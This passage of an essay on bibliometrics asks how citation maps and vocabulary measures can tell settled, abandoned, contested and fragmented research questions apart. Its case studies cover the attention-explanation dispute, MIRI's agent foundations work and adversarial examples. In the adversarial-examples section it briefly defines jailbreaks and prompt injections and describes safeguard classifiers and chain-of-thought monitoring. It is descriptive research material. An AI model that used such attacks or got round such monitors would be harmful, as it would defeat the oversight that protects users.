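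A better use of such a classifier is to choose which citations people should read. In the example, a specialist could read the 67 flagged citations instead of all 1,000 and would find 18 of the 20 disputes. This would make it more practical to find the hostile citations in smoking research, which Traag considered infeasible, though a specialist would still have to read the flagged citations.

### Measuring consensus by vocabulary

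Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, looked for consensus without using citations. They reasoned that researchers who share theories, methods and questions will concentrate their language on a few words, while competing schools will spread it over many. They tested this on the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles from 1991 to 2011, in eight disciplines. Their measure is

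consensus = 1 − H ÷ log V, where H = −sum over all words of p × log p

Here p is a word's share of all the words in the sample, V is the number of different words, and H is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when every word is equally common. In a vocabulary of four words, consensus is 0 if each word makes up a quarter of the sample, and about 0.32 if one word makes up 70 percent and the others 10 percent each.

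The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences, and economics and psychology scored higher than sociology and political science. This matches the usual ranking of disciplines from "hard" to "soft". Evans and colleagues also compared each discipline's words from one three-year period to the next. In the natural sciences, more of the vocabulary changed, but the most frequent words stayed more stable. They interpreted this as rapid discovery around a fixed core, and thought that social scientists kept returning to the same topics.

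Like a text map, the method could cover forum posts, but it measures shared vocabulary, and opponents often use the same words. If everyone in AI safety started writing about language models, the consensus score could rise even if they disagreed about everything else.

The length of the samples may also affect the scores. In the last period, the physics sample had 983,417 words and the sociology sample 58,416. Longer samples contain more rare words, which raises log V faster than H. If word frequency were inversely proportional to rank in both disciplines, the difference in vocabulary size alone would put physics about 0.02 ahead. This probably explains only part of the gap, and Evans and colleagues got similar results from broader samples. But when a single field is tracked over time, its growth alone could look like rising consensus, as it can with scaled modularity. Comparing samples of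 equal length would avoid this.

### Is attention an explanation?

A dispute in interpretability research shows that opponents can share a vocabulary, a set of readers and a cluster. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published "Attention is not Explanation", and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with "Attention is not not Explanation".

Attention is a part of a neural network that gives each word in a text a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on a weighted average of its representations of the words. Researchers often presented these weights as explanations of the network's predictions. For example, if a network classifies a film review as positive and "superb" has the largest weight, they might say that the word led to the classification.

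*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises two objections from Jain and Wallace. Attention weights often failed to correlate with another measure of a word's importance, based on how much small changes to the input affect the output. A completely different set of weights could also often lead to the same prediction.

Different weights can produce the same average. Suppose a network represents three words by the numbers 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of 0.82. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give the same average, but the second word now looks decisive instead of the first. Such cases were more likely in the networks in the dispute, because their representation of each word also carried information about its neighbours.

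Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just its attention weights. They proposed four tests:

1. Give every word the same weight and see whether the network does worse.
2. Train the network several times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. Put the learned weights into a simpler network and see whether they help it.
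4. Train a whole new network to make the same predictions with different weights.

According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), equal weights worked about as well as learned ones on some datasets, so attention was not essential for those tasks. But the learned weights made the simpler network significantly better, which suggests that they captured something real about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter could sometimes train networks with very different weights, but those weights did badly when transferred to the simpler network.

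One point of disagreement is whether an explanation has to be unique. Jain and Wallace argued that if very different attention weights lead to the same prediction, no particular set explains it. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. Their conclusions were closer than their papers' titles suggest, and both could be right. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often do not provide meaningful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that this did not disprove the weights' usefulness.

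A map would almost certainly put Jain and Wallace's "Attention is not Explanation" and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", in one cluster. The reply cites the original directly, and every later paper that cites both adds to their co-citation link. Even if an analyst marked the direct citation as hostile, it would be a single link among many neutral ones from later papers. Comparing the text wouldn't separate them either, because the titles differ by one "not".

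A classifier that reads one sentence at a time might miss a hostile citation. In their abstract, Wiegreffe and Pinter cite Jain and Wallace in a sentence that only reports the earlier paper's claim. They challenge that claim in the next sentence, which has no citation.

### What later papers made of the dispute

Ten passages from papers posted on arXiv between March 2022 and July 2026 give a rough idea of how later researchers saw the dispute. They come from two searches rather than a random sample, and such searches are more likely to find papers that discuss the debate than papers that cite it in passing.

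Five of the ten treat the question as open. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls it contentious and advises great care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the debate unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has proved its case. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) still mentions an active debate, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested.

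Three papers find attention weights inadequate on their own and turn to other methods. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) accepts Jain and Wallace's criticism and describes a shift towards testing what causes a model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends methods that combine attention across a model's layers or trace a prediction back through the whole network. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) say that Wiegreffe and Pinter resolved the dispute and that researchers then began to switch off parts of models to see what changed.

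*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter and uses attention as a partial explanation, while *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* describes the experiments without taking a position.

Most of these citations would count as mentions under the three-label scheme, because the writers report both papers without endorsing or attacking either. The phrase search does little better, since at most two of the ten passages contain a sentence that would pass Lamers and colleagues' strictest rules. Writers tend to say there is a debate in one sentence and cite the papers in the next, or to use words that are not on the list, such as "contested". The phrase search missed most of the passages even though the sample was collected by searching for the dispute by name, which should have favored it.

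Kadem and Zheng's claim that the dispute was resolved in 2019 is hard to reconcile with the five passages that describe it as open years later. Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with separating two questions: whether an explanation is *plausible*, meaning it makes sense to people, and whether it is *faithful*, meaning it correctly identifies what the model used. A set of weights can be plausible without being faithful. This describes well how the dispute split into narrower questions, but separating those questions did not answer them.

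Whether attention weights alone show what a model used is close to settled, since none of the ten passages argues that they do. Even the paper on predicting statutes, which defends attention, checks its explanations by deleting the sentences with the highest weights and seeing whether the prediction changes.

Researchers still disagree about whether attention gives a useful partial explanation, and newer methods also have problems. Kadem and Zheng describe experiments on BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. Removing a single head usually made little difference, and the heads with the largest weights were not necessarily the most important. But if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant even if the model needs one of them.

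Researchers seem to have largely moved on from the original experiments. *The elephant in the interpretability room* notes that the debate mostly concerned simple text classifiers with one attention mechanism. Interest then moved to transformers, which have many attention mechanisms and are the type of network behind today's language models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* examines the question in language models that generate text. Its experiments shift 16 to 24 percent of the attention to different words to test whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

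## Can a map tell a settled question from an abandoned one?

On the Map of Science, a cluster's size, growth rating and average article age describe how active it is. ETO's *Research Cluster Dataset* defines an article's age as the current year minus its publication year. All three figures can be the same for a settled question and an abandoned one.

The two imaginary questions from the first section each have 40, 38, 20, 7 and 2 papers in successive years. In the fifth year, the papers on each question have an average age of 3.0 years. If those 107 papers had come out in the reverse order, the average would be 1.0 years. Average age therefore helps to tell a shrinking literature from a growing one, but it can't show why a literature shrank.

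Falling citations are no better, because nearly every paper's citations eventually fall. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) analysed over 22 million papers in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*. Of the 14.7 million for which they measured the decline, 86 percent had already dropped below half of their peak annual citations. Suppose half of those 14.7 million papers dealt with settled questions and half with abandoned ones. Even if every paper on an abandoned question had dropped that far, 72 percent of the papers on settled questions must have done so too. The ratio in the odds formula would then be at most 1.4, which would move an observer from even odds to 58 percent.

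### Who still uses the result

The better signs that a question is settled come from work outside the cluster that uses the answer. ETO lists the clusters that cite a given cluster most and counts the patents from the last ten years that cite the cluster's articles. A cluster with hardly any new papers is more likely to contain a settled question if several growing clusters still cite it steadily.

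However, people can use a paper without accepting its conclusions, or even caring about them. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of how conflict splits small groups. Hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years, according to Ke and colleagues. Then Girvan and Newman used Zachary's diagram of one group's social ties to test an algorithm for finding clusters, and other network scientists adopted it as a standard test. Researchers outside the paper's field have now cited it a huge number of times, but those citations aren't evidence that anyone accepts Zachary's account of why groups split.

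Textbooks and review articles are more direct evidence, but someone has to read them. They usually state an accepted answer plainly, with a reference or two. If the question is contested, a fair review will describe the rival answers, and it may leave out a question that people have abandoned. Comparing successive editions of a textbook could show roughly when its treatment of a question changed. ETO treats any article with 100 to 1,000 references as a review, which helps to find reviews to read, although a long research paper can qualify too.

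AI safety is too young for most of its questions to have passed through several editions of a textbook. The nearest substitute is an annual review of research agendas in technical AI safety, which began in 2023. The third edition, by the research consultancy Arb Research, covers the year to 30 November 2025 and has about 800 links. Its *Methodology* describes two lists for agendas and organisations that published nothing that year. One is for those that were otherwise active, and the other, called the "Graveyard", is for those known to be inactive. In most cases the reviewers asked the people involved whether the review had missed any work.

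Asking people is a simple way to find out whether an agenda is inactive or just unpublished, which a map of publications can't show. But an agenda can be inactive because it succeeded or because it failed, so a listing in the Graveyard alone doesn't show whether a question was settled or abandoned. The reviewers also tried having AI build their categories from the papers, but found the results poor.

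The later work of the people who studied a question can also help. If they settled it, many would probably take up problems that depend on the answer and cite it there. If they abandoned it, their next papers would probably have little to do with it. A change of subject is weak evidence by itself, because people also move when a grant ends or an employer closes a team. It is more useful to check whether their first papers on the new subject rely on the old result.

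### Citations that vanish because everyone knows the result

A result can lose citations because it has become so widely accepted that researchers use it without citing the work that introduced it. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton called this *obliteration by incorporation*. Papers on general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 article.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often this happens. They worked with the full text of about a million papers, mostly in physics:

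1. They collected the passages around citations and used a topic model, a program that groups phrases and papers that tend to occur together.
2. They looked for *catchphrases*, which point to a single topic at least 95 percent of the time. "Quantum discord" qualified, while "quantum mechanics" was far too general.
3. They identified the founding papers of each topic, meaning those that received more than 5 percent of its citations.
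4. They counted a *hidden citation* whenever a paper used the catchphrase but cited none of the founding papers.

One study found 343 physics topics with hidden citations. On average, a founding paper had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The chance that a paper mentioning a topic would also cite a founding paper fell by about 20 percent over 20 years. That chance was also lower for topics mentioned more often, but it was almost unrelated to how many citations the topic already had.

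Comparing citations with mentions could help distinguish a settled question from an abandoned one. If a question is settled, papers may cite the original work less often but keep mentioning the result by name. If people have abandoned it, mentions should fall too. Suppose 100 papers a year mention a method and 50 of them cite its source. Twenty years later, 100 papers a year might still mention it, but only 40 cite the source. An analyst who counted only citations would see a decline of a fifth, even though papers mention the method as often as before.

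Going by the same numbers, obliteration by incorporation is usually too slow to explain a sudden collapse in citations. A decline of about 20 percent in 20 years cannot account for a fall of 95 percent in five. Some topics lose citations much faster than the average, but most questions in AI safety are only a few years old. If work on one of them suddenly stops being cited, common knowledge is an unlikely explanation unless papers still mention the question often by name.

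Some of the missing credit can also be recovered, because authors who leave out the founding paper often cite a review, a textbook or a later application instead. For most of the topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60 percent of hidden citations came with a reference to another paper that cited a founding one. When they also counted these indirect citations, the chance of credit rose over time instead of falling. An analyst with a complete citation network could therefore look two steps back from each new paper, which is easier than searching millions of full texts.

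However, a theory can be well known without being accepted. One of the most extreme cases in the study is a 1974 paper that proposed to merge the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces into one. It had 6.6 hidden citations for every ordinary one, though Meng and colleagues consider their figures for single papers provisional. Physicists have never confirmed that the three forces merge. Experiments in the 1980s ruled out the simplest version of the theory, because protons did not decay as quickly as it predicted. Physicists all know the idea, so they can mention it without a reference whether or not they believe it.

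Every topic in the study had also become famous enough to have its own catchphrase. The study therefore shows only what happens to successful ideas, and an analyst would need a sample of abandoned ones for comparison.

### Questions that wake up

Bibliometricians call neglected papers that become important much later *sleeping beauties*. The best-known example is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Ke and colleagues date its awakening to 1994. Someone who looked at its citations in 1960 could easily have thought the question was dead.

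Ke and colleagues score each paper by comparing its citations with a straight line from its first year to its best year:

B = sum over years up to the peak of (line − citations) ÷ max(1, citations)

For a paper with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 citations in its first five years, the line runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, so B is 2 + 4 + 6, or 12. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 citations scores zero. After four years without a citation, the first paper would also have scored zero. The score identifies sleepers only after their citations rise, so it can't help anyone decide whether a question that is quiet today is dead.

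Scores for delayed recognition show no natural dividing line between ordinary papers and extreme ones, and Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80 percent received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so an analyst who watches only the original field could miss the later recognition.

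A long silence is some evidence that a question has been abandoned. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) summarises an earlier study by van Raan, who found that a paper's chance of being rediscovered falls steeply the longer it goes almost uncited. The length of time matters less for papers that still get a few citations a year. But the most famous rediscovered papers went unnoticed for more than 50 years, and hardly any work on AI safety is that old. A lull of three or four years in this field is therefore weak evidence that a question has been abandoned for good.

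### Topics that change their names

A topic can also seem to disappear when people rename it. The 2023 edition of the annual review complained that alignment researchers had no common knowledge of what people had abandoned and why, or what they had renamed. Its lead author, who signs as Gavin, wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in five years.

The names kept changing after that. The 2023 edition's entry for "prosaic alignment" describes it as nudging base models by optimising their output. (A base model is a language model before the training that turns it into an assistant.) The 2025 edition has no entry under that name, but describes "iterative alignment" in the same words and estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work on it full time. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions was "externalised reasoning oversight" in 2023 and "chain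 of thought monitoring" in 2025. A yearly count of the older phrases could show two topics disappearing while work on both continued.

The field has had several names. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, turned to the problem around 2003. MIRI says the problem was then called "the Friendly AI problem". Gavin remembers the field as "AGI safety", after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Some academics now use "steerability" for part of the subject. A search for "alignment" would miss some of the earliest and newest work.

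Searching for a name can even miss the papers that started a topic. Of the 880 founding papers in the study of hidden citations, 79 percent did not contain their topic's catchphrase in the title or abstract, usually because other people coined it later. References and authors are a better guide. If papers under the new name cite the papers under the old one, and many of the same people wrote both, the topic has probably continued under the new name rather than been abandoned.

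### Signs of each state

The signs listed here cover the four states that are easiest to confuse. They are expectations drawn from the arguments above, not measured rates.

| State | Signs within the literature on the question | Signs elsewhere | Common false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Few papers still argue about the answer, though many may use it | Other clusters and textbooks treat the answer as a premise, sometimes without a citation | The topic is dead, because papers and citations have fallen |
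| Abandoned | Few new papers, and no result that later authors accept as the answer | Mentions fade along with citations, and former authors' new work does not depend on the old | The question is settled, because nobody argues about it any more |
| Contested | Papers cite rival answers and test or criticise them | Reviews describe more than one answer | Researchers agree, because they form one tight cluster |
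| Fragmented | Several groups study related problems with few citations between them | Each group has its own terms and its own reviews | The groups are hostile camps, because they rarely cite each other |

Before using the table, an analyst has to specify which question is at issue, because a single cluster can contain a settled question about whether something happens and an unsettled one about what to do about it.

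### Did researchers abandon alignment foundations?

Alignment foundations was the largest of the five clusters that Kirchner and colleagues found in 2022. Researchers in this area try to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to prove things about them. They ask, for example, how a machine should reason about a world that contains the machine itself.

Agent foundations' share of alignment research has shrunk, but this is weak evidence that its questions were either settled or abandoned. Kirchner and colleagues identify foundations as the historical origin of the field. The oldest part of a field starts with nearly all of the field's work, so its share has to fall as other parts appear. In Silva and Oduro's conference data, the share of agent foundations fell sharply even though the number of papers on it did not fall.

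Three people with ties to MIRI, Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, wrote up to 35 percent of the cluster's documents. A decision at MIRI could therefore have cut the cluster's output by up to a third without anyone learning anything new about the question.

MIRI made several such decisions. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, then moved its main effort in 2017 to a more engineering-heavy project to find alternatives to ordinary machine learning for building AI that people could align. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others turned to new experiments.

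MIRI was describing the project it had begun in 2017, not passing judgment on agent foundations. Work on foundations continued, and the same update gave two examples. Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* is a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. *Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider.

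The sharper break came later, and by January 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said this was because the organisation had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because governments and the public had been more receptive to warnings than it expected. That summer, Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of this change. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment research but described informing policymakers and the public as its new focus.

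None of these reasons is an answer to the questions the team was studying. MIRI thought the field was working to a deadline, so even a sound line of research could be too slow to be worth continuing. It also did not conclude that a rival approach had won, and in 2020 its leaders were as pessimistic about the alternatives as before. Anyone who took the growth of other clusters as a sign that their members had won the argument would misread MIRI's decision.

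Other people kept working on foundations. In 2025 Arb Research still listed agent foundations as a live agenda, with separate entries for related subjects, including a theory of how minds form concepts and a mathematical theory of learning agents. John Wentworth and a researcher who writes as "Diffractor", the fourth and fifth most frequent authors in the old cluster, appear under these two entries. A reader who checked only the "agent foundations" entry would wrongly think they had stopped working on foundations.

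During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI more broadly. If this is right, the work succeeded by being incorporated into the wider field, but the claim comes from an interested party. Someone could test it by counting how often outsiders use terms such as "embedded agency", with and without a citation. Even a high count wouldn't show that the question was settled, because "embedded agency" is the name of a problem, and people can adopt a way of posing a problem long before anyone solves it.

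The central questions are best described as still unsettled, with one leading institution largely withdrawn from them. Research on them continues on a small scale. Paper counts could not have established this. The evidence came mostly from statements by the people involved and from a review whose authors looked for each agenda by hand.

### Do researchers agree about adversarial examples?

Research on adversarial examples, by contrast, formed the largest cluster that Toner and Acharya found. The three robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017. The field's size and cohesion suggest that its members agree, but whether a question is settled depends on what they agree about.

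Researchers agree that image classifiers can be fooled. Anyone with the right software can alter a photograph so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have also done this with physical objects, using small stickers to make a system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Nobody has to defend the claim that this happens, so it is settled in the sense used here.

The two most cited papers in the robustness clusters are a 2014 paper that reported adversarial examples and a 2015 paper that offered a possible explanation for them. The 2015 paper had more than 6,000 citations by 2022. Toner and Acharya suggest that it had become the standard summary of early work on the subject. If so, many researchers probably cited it to refer to the problem, and an analyst cannot treat all 6,000 citations as support for the explanation.

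The question of how to prevent adversarial examples is different again, and the cluster's cohesion is misleading here. Toner and Acharya describe its papers as almost exclusively about creating adversarial examples and defending against them. Someone who breaks a defence has to cite it, and whoever proposes the next defence has to cite the attack. These citations hold the cluster together whether or not any defence works. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and a seventh in part. A citation map would show their paper as another link between attackers and defenders.

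More recent work suggests that researchers still lack a general solution. The 2025 review by Arb Research has an entry for safeguards, which are classifiers and monitors placed around a language model to catch *jailbreaks* and *prompt injections*. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read. The stated aim is to prevent harm even if the model itself has vulnerabilities. Researchers would need these safeguards much less if they knew how to make the model secure. The review also has an entry for attacking current models to find out how they fail.

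The apparent decline of adversarial robustness research could come from a change of target as well as a loss of interest. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in the conference count posted on LessWrong, but that count puts red-teaming and safeguards in separate categories, which together are larger than adversarial robustness. Not all of that work descends from research on altered photographs, but some of it deals with the same problem in language models.

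The size and cohesion of the cluster show agreement that the problem is real and worth studying, but not agreement on an explanation or a remedy. The lack of a remedy does not make the question contested, because researchers who propose different defences may all accept that none is good enough.

### Work that leaves no trace on the map

All of these signs depend on which documents the mapmaker has. For foundations research, the largest gap is forum writing, which conference counts leave out. Garrabrant alone wrote 95 documents in the foundations cluster, about twelve times the number of agent foundations papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences in 2025. Even Kirchner and colleagues left 479 documents from MIRI's website off their map, though their dataset included them.

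Unpublished work is harder to allow for. Most of MIRI's research in the years before 2020 was private by default, and MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative. A mapmaker would have seen papers on side projects but not the main project, which ran for more than three years and then failed. AI companies can also keep results private. If several had tried a safety method and found that it didn't work, the published literature would show only that few people wrote about it. Arb Research accepts that its review has the same weakness, since it uses only public information.

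Maps can also miss papers in languages other than English. ETO compares titles and abstracts with a multilingual model, so it can place a Chinese paper near an English one on the same subject if the paper is in its corpus. But ETO's separate count of AI safety articles covers only research in English. Arb Research searched arXiv for English phrases such as "AI safety", and reported that academic safety research in China was growing. If researchers settled a question in Chinese journals, an analyst who relied on these sources might conclude that nobody was working on it. Translating the search terms would be an easy first check.

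### How old are the clusters?

ETO regularly adds to the map, but only articles more than 1,000 days old helped define its clusters, so the map looks more current than its structure is. ETO gives the date of its last full clustering as "fall summer 2025", presumably an editing error.

If ETO drew the clusters on 1 July 2025, the cutoff was 5 October 2022, about eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. If it drew them on 1 October, the cutoff was 5 January 2023. The March 2023 date given earlier counts back from December 2025, when ETO recorded the new method in its change log. The limit for uncited articles was four years, so for clusters drawn in summer 2025, those articles must have come out before summer 2021.

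The delay matters most in a fast-growing field like this one. In the LessWrong count, 43 percent of the safety papers since 2019 came out in 2026, after ETO had drawn its clusters. ETO has to fit these papers into the existing clusters. A paper on jailbreaks that mostly cites older work on altered photographs would make the adversarial examples cluster look more active, even if nobody was studying altered photographs any more.

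A question that researchers settled or abandoned in 2024 would therefore not yet have changed the map's boundaries. A paper from 1 January 2024 passed the 1,000-day mark only on 27 September 2026, so the next full clustering is the first it could affect.
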